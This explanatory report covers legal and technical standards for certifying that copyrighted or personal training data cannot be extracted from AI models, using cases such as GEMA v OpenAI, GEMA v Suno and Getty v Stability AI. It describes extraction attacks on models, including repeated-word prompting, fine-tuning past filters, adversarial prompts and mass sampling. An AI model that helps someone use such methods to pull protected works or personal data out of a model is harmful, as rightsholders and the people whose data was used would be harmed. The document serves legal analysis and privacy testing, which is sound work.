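# Certifying that training data cannot be reconstructed from an AI model

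## What it means to reconstruct training data from a model

Reconstructing training data means recovering material from an AI model that was trained on it. The material may be a chapter of a novel, a newspaper article, a song lyric or a private person's address. Non-reconstructability means that nobody can recover the protected material from the model by stated means and to a stated degree of likeness. The question has reached the courts mainly through copyright. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than one hundred pending suits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed on whether a model can contain a copy of a work.

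### How a model stores and produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. For example, if the training data included fairy tales, "time" gets most of the probability after "once upon a". The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training, often many billions of them. The weights contain everything the model retains of its training data.

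Training begins with random weights. Software feeds the model a passage from the training data, compares the computed probabilities with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly so that the actual token becomes more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Formally, training looks for weights W that make the following loss small:

L(W) = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; W)

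Here xᵢ is the i-th token of a training text. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave probability 1 to every actual next token, which would mean it could recite the training data. The formula does not distinguish between a regularity of English and the wording of one page in one book.

To generate text, software picks a next token, adds it to the prompt (the text the user supplied) and runs the computation again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. Most products sample instead: they draw the token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. The chance of getting a particular passage y from a prompt p in a single attempt is the product of the chances of its tokens:

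P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For a passage of training data, this product is the extraction probability.

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) reports the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3 70B assigned to the words of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky devised to be grammatical but meaningless. After "Colorless", the word "green" had a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". Each remaining word had a probability above 0.9, so the model would complete the sentence in at least one attempt in seven. Completing an ordinary five-word sentence would be very weak evidence that a model was reproducing its training data, because it might do so from general knowledge of English. The evidence is stronger here because that knowledge would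 not make "sleep" a likely word after "colorless green ideas".

The model has no file containing the sentence, and most of its training data cannot have survived word for word. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At 17 bits per token, that is about 255 trillion bits, while the weights occupy about 1.1 trillion. Ordinary text is redundant, but not nearly enough to be compressed that far. The model therefore retains its training data unevenly. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) amends the comparison to say that some parts of the picture are blurred and others are perfectly sharp.

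AI companies have argued that their models do not store training texts as files. In one lawsuit, Anthropic told the court that its model's parameters hold statistical correlations, not the texts themselves. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a correlation can be as general as the usual length of a cat's whiskers or as specific as the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of a Douglas Adams novel. Enough of these specific correlations amount to the novel, so the same weights can hold both statistical correlations and the text.

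Certifying a model is difficult because no tool can list the works it could reproduce. A single weight contributes to how the model handles many unrelated texts, so a certifier cannot confirm that a book is absent by looking it up in the weights.

### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation and reconstruction

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. "Memorized" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that a model learns as a person does.

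Reconstruction *from the model* excludes text that came from the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and it did. It also repeated a parody they had written about the recipes of the Starlight Diner, which could not have been in the training data, so repeating the monologue was not evidence of memorization. The comparison text provides a baseline, which is the chance that the model would produce the same words if the protected item had never been in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal rule that a training passage counts as memorized only if its probability exceeds what comparable passages from outside the training data reach.

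A *near-exact* copy may differ from the original in small ways. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, it showed GPT-4 continuing one of its articles with "yellow cabs" where the paper had printed "signature yellow cabs". Cooper and Grimmelmann set no threshold for such differences, and mention 5 percent of a passage's length only as an example of one a researcher might choose.

Researchers usually consider a portion *substantial* if it is at least 50 tokens long. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, equates this with about 37 words and gives "two cups on the table" as an example of a match too short to show anything. The conversion depends on the text, so a claim that gives length in words is not equivalent to one that gives it in tokens. In the training data of GPT-Neo, an older model, 50 tokens averaged 25 words.

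The last part, *that specific piece* of training data, excludes looser resemblance. When asked for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, England, ChatGPT produced pictures of a recognizable Vader. No such picture existed for the model to copy, so the output is not memorization. It may still raise a copyright problem, since the law can protect characters as well as texts. A certificate that training data cannot be reconstructed would not address that problem.

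A hypothetical example shows how the four terms differ. Suppose a developer trains a model on a newspaper article about taxi licences, and the trained model assigns very high probabilities to the article's wording.

- The model has memorized the article from the moment training ends, even if nobody ever types a prompt.
- A student asks for a history of taxi licences and receives four paragraphs of the article. That is regurgitation, which requires no intention on the user's part.
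- The newspaper's lawyer pastes in the opening paragraph in order to get the rest, and gets it. That is extraction: regurgitation on purpose.
- An engineer who holds the weights recovers the article by analysing them directly, without asking the model to write anything. That is reconstruction, a term that covers every way of getting the text out, prompting included.

Technical papers often use "extraction" without implying intent. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), for instance, uses the word for any reconstruction of training data in a model's generated output. Much of this vocabulary comes from A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, and co-authors, so its use in many papers is weaker evidence of general agreement than it looks.

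Because "by any means" includes techniques that nobody has invented yet, a developer who promises that a model has memorized none of its training data is making a promise about those techniques too. Researchers led by a team at Google DeepMind once told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and began to emit other text, some of it training data. OpenAI had previously claimed that its training methods kept such models from memorizing, but the model had memorized that text before anyone knew how to extract it. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that no known method guarantees that a model has not memorized data it trained on.

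Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object to drawing legal conclusions from any of this. They note that an encrypted PDF contains as much information as the readable version, but is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key. They add that successful attacks depend on what the attacker already knows. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model by prompting it with other passages from the book. The prompt did not contain the extracted text, so the objection does not show that the text came from anywhere but the weights. But an attack open only to people who own the book is a different threat from one open to everyone, and a certificate should state which it covers.

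### The model and the system

The model is the trained weights, and the system is the product around them, including its filters, its standing instructions and perhaps a search tool. An input filter can reject a request for song lyrics, and an output filter can withhold an answer that matches a database of protected works. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this arrangement to Google Books. Its database holds scans of complete books, including the one page in every ten that it permanently withholds from readers, and it shows the rest in snippets of an eighth of a page.

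A system can therefore be safe even if its model is not. The French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts system-level protection as a practical measure. MLex's *AI model providers get French privacy watchdog's views on GDPR applicability* (2025) quotes its recommendation of "robust filters in the system encapsulating the model". Such filters work only while everyone has to use the model through the system. People who download published weights get the model without the filters. Even customers of a closed product may be able to get around some of its defences if the company lets them fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. Cooper recounts experiments in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted pieces of New York Times articles.

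Conversely, a chatbot with a search tool can fetch an article from the web and print it in full even though the model never trained on it. The publisher may have a grievance, but the chatbot did not reconstruct the article from the model's weights.

### What a certificate contains

A certificate consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and a person or organisation accountable for both. Without an accountable party, it is a research report. Europe's privacy regulators already work with something similar. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), on which they sit, advised them in an opinion on AI models to review the documentation a developer supplies to show that a model is anonymous.

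Developers have an interest in being believed. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) explains that the EU's data protection law applies to a model when someone can extract personal data from it by means reasonably likely to be used, and gives providers a method for checking whether this is possible. Rightsholders want evidence that training data can be extracted, and Cooper reports that plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs have been asking whether a particular extraction study would hold up. Customers also have a stake. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if a model is an infringing copy of a book, anyone who copies the model also infringes, including a company that downloads the weights to build a product.

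Regulators lack tools for testing the privacy of models. CNIL's *PANAME*, the page announcing a project to build a shared software library for such tests, notes that no unified framework for them exists. The partners started work in June 2025, and CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited outside organisations to try the library.

The evidence behind a certificate can be a test result, a mathematical bound, or a record of how the developer trained the model.

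A test result records what a stated procedure produced when run against the model. A long match that exceeds the baseline refutes the developer's claim that training data cannot be reconstructed, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) prove that anyone can check a demonstrated leak quickly, while certifying that no leak exists is, in general, a problem with no known efficient method. Even a successful certification of this sort holds only for a declared set of prompts, rule for choosing tokens and criterion for what counts as a leak.

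A mathematical bound is a theorem about the training procedure. The best-known example is differential privacy, which limits how much one protected unit, such as a document, can change the outcome of training. Unlike a test, a bound can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. But it holds only if the developer ran the procedure the theorem describes, and it may limit a different quantity from the one in the claim. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) cites a proof that a model can prevent an attacker from learning whether a text was in its training data and still allow extraction, and that the reverse is also possible. The paper then derives conversions from one family of privacy guarantees to two of the measures that researchers use in practice.

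The record covers the sources of the data, the filtering, the removal of duplicates, and the code and settings of the training run. It supports the simplest argument, that a model cannot have memorized a text that was never in its training data. But a text's absence is hard to establish, because near-copies count and other works may quote it. Cooper and colleagues found that Suzanne Collins's novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so a developer who deleted every file of the poem but kept the novel would still be training on Poe's lines.

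Regulators expect a mixture of evidence that a model is anonymous. A presentation by the EDPB (2025) sorts this evidence into model design, audits, tests of resistance to attack, and documentation, which includes theoretical resistance to re-identification.

None of this evidence can support the claim "the training data cannot be reconstructed", because the claim doesn't specify who is trying, by what means, or how close the copy must be. The person trying could be a stranger at a chat window, a customer with permission to fine-tune, or a rival holding both the weights and a copy of the book. The means include the number of attempts. If a passage has a one in a thousand chance of being extracted on each attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a thousand attempts have about a 63 percent chance of extracting it at least once, and three thousand have about a 95 percent chance.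 For this reason, Cooper and colleagues call a memorized passage extractable only relative to a fixed procedure and a fixed number of queries. The required closeness matters because a model that never yields 50 exact tokens in a row may still yield a whole page with one word in twenty changed.

IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* reports that a model counts as anonymous only if anyone trying to get personal data out of it has an "insignificant" chance of success. That assessment covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used", whether the developer or somebody else is trying. The EDPB therefore specifies whose efforts count and limits the means to be considered, but it sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

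## What the law asks of a trained model

The EDPB's wording applies to personal data, and copyright law has no equivalent. Statutes define a copy without mentioning prompts or probabilities, so judges have had to work out when a trained model contains a work. A court in Munich has twice found songs in a model's weights, while the High Court in London found none of Getty's photographs in the weights of an image generator. No American court has decided the question. The losing side in each European case has appealed or was expected to, so anyone certifying a model in December 2026 is working to standards that may change.

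### Lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German collecting society that manages rights for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It had prompted ChatGPT, using GPT-4 and agents built with GPT-4o, and received the lyrics either exactly or with small changes. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) gives an example prompt, a simple request for the chorus of the pop hit "Atemlos". On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on almost every point.

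Under German copyright law, which follows a 2001 EU directive, a reproduction must physically fix the work and make it perceptible to people, if only with technical help. The court found that the weights fixed the lyrics because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in them, and that ChatGPT's interface made them perceptible. It did not need to know how the weights did this. In a passage translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judges call it irrelevant whether one speaks of storing the training data or, as OpenAI preferred, of parameters that reflect patterns learned from all of it. The court also rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and may answer the same prompt differently each time.

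GEMA proved its case by comparing the original lyrics with ChatGPT's output. According to Meese, the court found this convincing even without knowing the particular data used to train the model. The judges ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex. This is an informal estimate of the baseline. It is sound for most of a lyric but would be much less reliable for a two-line refrain built from stock phrases.

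A claimant needs only one simple prompt that makes the model output some of a lyric to show that the lyric is reproducibly contained. Showing the opposite is harder for a developer, because the ruling sets no number of failed prompts that would be enough and no minimum length for the reproduced portion.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its outputs, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered damages and required OpenAI to disclose how it had used the lyrics and the revenue from that use. A filter could keep the lyrics out of the outputs, but it would leave the weights unchanged, and the court treated the weights themselves as a reproduction. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the order also covers storage of the songs on any infrastructure in Germany. As of September 2026, the summary listed the case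 as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### Melodies in Suno, and 176 identical prompts

On 31 July 2026 the same chamber decided a second claim by GEMA, against Suno, an American company whose product turns written prompts into finished songs. The claim covered the music, but not the lyrics, of six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Atemlos durch die Nacht". An analysis published by Conventus Law explains the reasoning in detail.

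GEMA's prompts contained a song's lyrics, its title and a style tag, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The judges accepted that lyrics constrain the music a little, because stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats, but the same lyrics can be set to entirely different tunes. So if the output reproduced the original tune, that tune had to have come from the model.

Suno replied that GEMA had provoked the results, pointing to 338 prompts entered with full lyrics. GEMA's own exhibits showed that it had repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court defined steering as using evaluative or suggestive prompts to push a model towards a particular result. It reasoned that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the input, the parameters and the resulting probabilities stay the same each time. One matching output per work was therefore enough.

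The court was right that repeating a prompt does not change the probability of extraction on each attempt, but repetition does make an accidental resemblance more likely to appear at some point. A resemblance with a one in a thousand chance of arising by accident has about a 16 percent chance of appearing at least once in 176 attempts. An accidental match across a whole melody is surely much rarer than that, and the judges found both the melody and the way the song builds in the output for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". For a looser resemblance, the number of attempts would matter a good deal. The obvious check is to run the same number of prompts for comparable songs that the model never trained on and see whether the outputs resemble those songs.

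Nobody seems to have offered the court such a comparison. It refused to appoint an expert and compared the music itself, note by note, from the standpoint of an average listener. It also faulted Suno for neither addressing the research in evidence nor offering another explanation for the matches. A developer that had run its own comparison tests could at least have presented the results.

The number of attempts did matter to GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available to the public, a right that depends on people being able to access a work when they choose. The court rejected this claim because someone who may need 176 attempts cannot do that. But it found that Suno had infringed a broader right of communication to the public by offering a model that held the works ready for retrieval. At one match in 176, ten thousand such requests would yield about 57 recognisable copies, and Suno's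 site had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024.

The ruling also loosened the test. In the OpenAI case the court had described the lyrics as copied "completely". In Suno it held that a model memorizes a work when its parameters contain at least part of the work's content, beyond the patterns and correlations that a model normally extracts. Audio models discard fine detail by design, so the copy need not be exact. Which part of the work survives matters more than how much. This makes certification harder, because a count of matching tokens or notes measures how much survives.

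Suno also argued that a reproduction must be stored in a stable, addressable place from which anyone can retrieve it repeatedly, whatever the context. The court thought the model met that condition for someone with full access to its parameters, although Suno's customers only have access to a website. It added that the law does not require repeatable retrieval anyway. The judgment was not final when the Conventus Law analysis appeared. According to the analysis, an appeal was expected, and the likely grounds included the standard for memorization and the 176 prompts.

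### No photographs in Stable Diffusion

On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, outside Britain, so to win on this part of its claim, the photo agency Getty had to show that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country.

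English law treats electronic storage in any medium as copying, and the judge accepted that this includes storage in the cloud. But an article can be an infringing copy only if it has at some time contained a copy. The judge relied on *Sony v Ball*, where a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's works, during or after training.

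That finding came from the experts, who explained that image generators of this type learn the statistics of patterns instead of storing pictures. They compared the training collection, about 220 terabytes, with the model's weights, which take up 3.44 gigabytes. The collection is roughly 64,000 times larger, so the weights cannot contain all the images, though they could contain a few. The judge accepted that such models can memorize, for example, a watermark that appears on a great many training images. Getty did not allege that any of its copyright works had been memorized, and the judge recorded no evidence that any had.

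Taylor Wessing concludes that the two courts took comparable approaches and reached different results because the evidence differed. GEMA presented lyrics that ChatGPT had produced on request, and Getty presented nothing equivalent. But the courts' reasoning also differed, because the London judge relied on the distinction between storing works and learning patterns, which the Munich judges called irrelevant. If a claimant showed a London court a photograph that Stable Diffusion had reproduced on request, the court would have to decide whether weights that can regenerate a picture contain it. The judge in *Getty* did not decide that question, so a developer who cites the case as authority that models hold no copies overstates the ruling. The Court of Appeal heard the appeal in November 2026.

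### Whether weights can be a copy at all

Developers rely heavily on the argument that a model is too small to store its training data. Suno told the Munich court that its parameters could not hold even 1 percent of that data. The judges answered that GEMA had claimed only that they held six songs. Research had linked retention to how often a work appears in the training data, and Suno itself had described that mechanism for popular songs. The judges' answer is correct, because models retain their training data unevenly, and a hit that appears in the data many times is the sort of work one would expect them to retain.

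Another argument is that the model is a neutral tool, and the user who gets a protected text out of it is the one doing the copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann, who reject this view, cite a satire by the economist Tyler Cowen called *Toothpick producers violate NYT copyright*. In it, you can read any newspaper article off a toothpick by measuring it at exactly the right point and converting the number into letters. The toothpick contributes nothing, since all the information is in the instruction about where to measure.

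The toothpick comparison fails for a request like GEMA's. A prompt asking for the chorus of "Atemlos" contains hardly any of the chorus, so the words have to come from somewhere else. The comparison is still a fair caution about long prompts and very large numbers of attempts, because the result shows less about the weights when the user has to supply more text or sift through more outputs.

The form in which the weights hold a work also matters. The Munich court compared the model to an image file whose information is scattered and to an MP3, which discards sounds the ear would not notice. An MP3 is clearly a copy of a song, but it plays the same song every time, while Suno's model might produce that song once in 176 attempts. Lemley and Cooper say this difference poses a difficulty because copyright law has never had to decide whether information that might or might not yield a work is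 itself a copy of the work.

Haviv and colleagues prefer to leave this question open. They want researchers to assess copyright risk from outputs, using measures that follow legal doctrine by separating literal from non-literal copying and works with thick protection from works with thin. The law protects a novel against fairly loose imitation, but a plain factual text only against nearly word-for-word copying. A rule that counts 50 matching tokens treats both works alike. This criticism of the usual measurements is persuasive, but the advice doesn't go far enough for a developer with servers in Germany, because the Munich court found an infringement in the weights separately from the one in the outputs.

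### The American position

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the aid of a machine. Under plain random sampling, a language model gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so in principle anyone could reproduce any text from any model, given enough attempts. Read literally, the definition would therefore make every model a copy of everything ever written. Avoiding that result requires a limit on how difficult a work can be to reproduce and still count as reproducible.

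Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will take the second course. Under their functional test, the weights count as a copy of a given book or song only when a user can get it out of the model without much difficulty. The same weights can therefore count as a copy of one book but not another. This could presumably also change after the model's release if somebody published an easier extraction method. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, but think it is the most likely result under current law. Lemley discloses having represented defendants in several of the cases they discuss, including Meta and Anthropic, and having no clients as of July 2026.

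GEMA's request for a chorus would count as straightforward extraction on almost any reading. Its attempts against Suno are less clear, because GEMA typed in the complete lyrics and needed as many as 176 attempts to get one match. That may have satisfied the Munich court, but most people would not call it straightforward.

Existing American rulings don't settle whether a model that has memorized a book contains a copy of it. Some early claimants made a related argument, that a model is a derivative work (a new work based on an existing one) merely because it was trained on their work. Courts generally rejected this. The Munich chamber applied American law to the training Suno carried out in the United States, but left open whether the weights were a further reproduction under that law.

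American courts have considered evidence about extraction when deciding fair use, the defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in June 2025, a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had trained the models further to keep them from outputting memorized text. An expert used adversarial prompts designed to defeat that training, but could not get any model to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the books. The judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the plaintiffs' books in any meaningful way, and weighed this in deciding whether the training had harmed the market for the books.

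Of these rulings, *Kadrey* gives developers the most encouragement to test, because failed attempts at extraction counted in Meta's favour. But the precedent is narrow. The finding covers certain books, one expert's prompts and the models as they then were, and researchers have extracted far longer passages of some other books from Llama models. The court was also assessing market harm, which is a separate question from whether the weights hold a copy. Text that nobody can practically read won't replace buying the book, even if the weights do hold a copy.

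### The exception for text and data mining

EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. The EU's copyright directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Much of the industry's legal position in Europe depends on whether training a model fits that definition.

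The Munich court accepted in both cases that the exception applies to training generative models, but only to the copying needed to prepare the training data, such as converting files and making back-ups. It does not cover a work that ends up in the weights. The court reasoned that patterns in word choice or syntax are information about a text, whereas memorization copies the text itself and interferes with the author's ability to exploit it. Because the exception gives authors no payment, the judges saw no reason to extend it to memorized works.

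In *Suno* the judges went further and held that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, training on protected works falls outside the exception entirely. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that no known method rules memorization out, so the holding, taken literally, would mean that the exception never covers training on protected works. A less drastic reading would require the developer to show that memorization did not happen in the particular model. A certificate would then be relevant to whether the training was lawful, as well as to the release of the model. Under either reading, the judgment puts the risk of memorization on the provider.

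The EU's highest court may not resolve this soon. In its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains about Google's chatbot Gemini. Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the judges, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers training on protected works generally permitted under the exception. That view is hard to reconcile with the broadest statement in *Suno*.

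But Szpunar also advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and because the right in question covers only "online use" of the press, which training is not. He therefore discusses training, including the trained model itself, only for completeness. At the start of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) warns that some views on the hypothetical matters are provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. If they follow it, their judgment will not decide whether weights contain a copy.

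### Duties to prevent copying in outputs

Several authorities ask what a provider did to stop protected text from reaching users, which is a question about the system.

In *GEMA v OpenAI* the court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT produced, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and operated it. The court accepted that responsibility could pass to a user who "provoked" an output, but a simple request for a song did not count as provocation. Under the *Suno* ruling, direct liability depends on both the model having memorized the work and the work appearing in response to open-ended prompts. Conventus Law infers that a provider whose infringing outputs appeared only in response to steering prompts would not be directly liable on this reasoning, and would instead face the separate rules for intermediaries. It expects future cases to be fought over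 the line between the two kinds of prompt. A certifier should therefore record results from plain requests separately from results from elaborate attacks, because they have different legal weight.

Szpunar's answer in *Like Company* concerns articles that Gemini fetches from the web while it composes a reply. The chatbot may repeat facts, but the provider can infringe press rights if the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier, or if the reply reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the example the publisher relied on. One of its sites had reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini's summary added a pool measuring 25 metres by 15 that the article did not mention. Szpunar thought the summary did not appear to infringe.

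The provider is responsible for infringing replies if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, points out that the opinion does not specify these measures, and suggests instructions against quoting, limits on the length of borrowed passages, and comparison with the original article. This condition determines who is responsible for replies built from retrieved articles. It is no defence to a claim that the weights themselves contain a work, so a developer should be careful about relying on it in a certificate about a model.

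The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes a similar duty in its copyright chapter. Companies that sign it commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also agree to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users against such uses in the documentation. The duty applies whether the company builds the final product or supplies the model to somebody else.

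Signing the code is voluntary, and it requires reasonable efforts, whereas the Munich rulings require a result. A model that contains a complete lyric but reliably refuses to output it could satisfy the code and still infringe under *GEMA v OpenAI*. Suno tried to justify its conduct by citing compliance with the EU's AI Act. The court replied that complying with the Act and complying with copyright law are separate matters, and quoted the code's statement that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

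### Personal data

The duties in data protection law do not apply to an anonymous model, so developers have a reason to prove that nobody can get personal data out of theirs. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Both conditions must hold for every individual whose data was used in training, so a low average likelihood is not enough if one person's address can still be extracted.

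The opinion is also the most specific of these texts about evidence. The board wants developers to test their models against regurgitation, reconstruction and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data without recovering the record. The board cautions that success in such tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tried. In its guidance, CNIL also calls on providers to attack their own models. Both texts show what European regulators are likely to ask for, though neither is a court ruling.

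A copyright test cannot replace the privacy test. A name and telephone number may take up fewer than 20 tokens, so a search for 50-token matches would miss them, even though they could be all that matters to the person concerned. The privacy test does not cover copyright either, because most of a novel contains no personal data. It is also more lenient about means. It depends on what people are reasonably likely to do, given the cost, time and available technology, and it can give different results for a model kept inside a company and one that anybody can download. In *Suno*, by contrast, the court assumed full access to the parameters, although Suno had never published them.

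### What each test leaves unspecified

| Authority | Test | Status | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Regional Court, *GEMA v OpenAI* | The weights "reproducibly" contain the work | Appeal pending as of September 2026 | How many attempts a claimant may make, how much of the work must come back, and when a prompt provokes the output |
| Munich Regional Court, *GEMA v Suno* | The parameters take over part of the work's content, beyond general patterns | Not final when reported; appeal expected | The lowest extraction probability that counts, which part of a work is enough, and what evidence would rebut a match |
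| High Court, *Getty v Stability AI* | The model has at some time contained a copy | Appeal heard in November 2026 | Whether weights that have memorized a work contain a copy of it |
| Advocate General, *Like Company v Google* | A reply built from a retrieved article replaces the original; the provider lacks credible and effective countermeasures | Advisory; judgment awaited | Which countermeasures are adequate, as Cornelißen notes |
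| US courts, as Lemley and Cooper predict | Extracting the work is straightforward | No ruling on whether weights are a copy | How much skill, expense and repetition is still straightforward, and how much of the work the prompt may supply |
| EDPB and CNIL | Obtaining personal data by reasonably likely means is insignificantly likely | Guidance in force | A number for "insignificant", and how many attacks to try |
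| EU code of practice, copyright chapter | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards against infringing reproduction of training content | Voluntary | How often a safeguard may fail, and how close to the original an output must be to count |

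## Turning a legal standard into a claim that can be tested

Nobody can test whether a model "reproducibly" contains an article, or whether the chance of getting someone's address out of it is "insignificant", until those words have a measurable meaning. Giving them one takes six choices:

- the protected unit u, such as a passage, an article or a whole work
- the degree of likeness at which an output counts as a copy of u
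- the access allowed, which may be a chat window, the model's output probabilities or its weights
- the attempts allowed, both their number n and their kind
- the highest acceptable probability δ that those attempts succeed
- the baseline, which is the chance of the same result from a model that never trained on u

The claim then has a definite form. For every protected unit u,

Pₙ(u) ≤ max(δ, Bₙ(u))

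Here Pₙ(u) is the chance that at least one of n attempts using the stated means produces something that counts as u. Bₙ(u) is the same chance for a model trained without u. In words, nobody using the stated means has more than a δ chance of getting the text, unless it is so predictable that a model trained without it would be as likely to produce it.

### The protected unit

A claim about the average passage does not establish that any particular work is protected. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer could therefore report the average accurately and still lose a case about that novel.

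Even when a limit holds for every unit, the total risk grows with the size of the collection. Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 articles in the training data, and a certificate allows each a 1 percent chance of extraction. Someone who makes the permitted number of attempts on every article can expect to extract up to 1,000 of them. A publisher would therefore want a second limit for the whole archive.

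If a hundred websites carry the same agency report, a promise about one file gives little protection, because the model could have learned the text from the other ninety-nine. For copyright, the sensible unit to certify is usually the work with all its copies.

### When an output counts as a copy

Take this invented sentence as the protected text:

"The ferryman kept two ledgers, one for the living and one for the drowned, and every spring he carried a few names from the first to the second."

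Suppose a model produces a near copy:

"The ferryman kept two registers, one for the living and one for the dead, and every spring he moved a few entries from the first to the second."

In another attempt it produces a retelling:

The boatman listed the living villagers in one notebook and those who had drowned in the river in another. When the thaw came, he would copy some names from the first notebook into the second.

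An exact-match test accepts only the original 30 words. The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of words that both texts contain. Edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Measure | Rule | Near copy | Retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | All 30 words identical | No match | No match |
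| Longest common substring | At least 15 words in a row | No match (8 words) | No match (1 word) |
| Edit distance | At most 3 word changes | Match (3 changes) | No match (at least 29 changes) |
| Human judgement | Substantially similar expression | Almost certainly a match | Arguable |

Three changed words were enough to defeat the substring test because they were spread through the sentence. Edit distance handles such changes better. Hamming distance, a simpler measure, only counts the positions at which two texts differ, so one extra word at the beginning would make nearly every later position count as a difference.

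The choice of measure affects the results. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested the language model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. They could extract 1.42 percent of passages exactly and 2.57 percent when they also accepted near copies. Accepting near copies raised some passages from no measurable risk to an extraction probability above 85 percent.

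They also use a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and an older model, Llama 1 13B, to show how this happens. The model had a 14.3 percent chance of producing the exact wording. It had chances of 14.8 and 6.7 percent of producing two versions with trivial differences, so the chance of getting one of the three was about 36 percent. Greedy decoding produced one of the altered versions, so a test that combined it with exact matching would have recorded no extraction.

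None of these measures detects the retelling, but American copyright law might count it as a copy. The legal test is substantial similarity, which courts apply differently. As Lemley and Cooper explain, the federal appeals court that covers California compares the works objectively and then considers how a lay observer would respond. The court that covers New York asks whether the defendant took too much of what pleases a lay audience. Neither test can be converted into a threshold number of words.

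Haviv and colleagues' distinction between novels and plain factual texts also matters here. If the ferryman is fictional, the author invented the two books and the yearly transfer of names, and a court might find that the retelling copies them. If he was real and the sentence reports what he did, the retelling is probably lawful.

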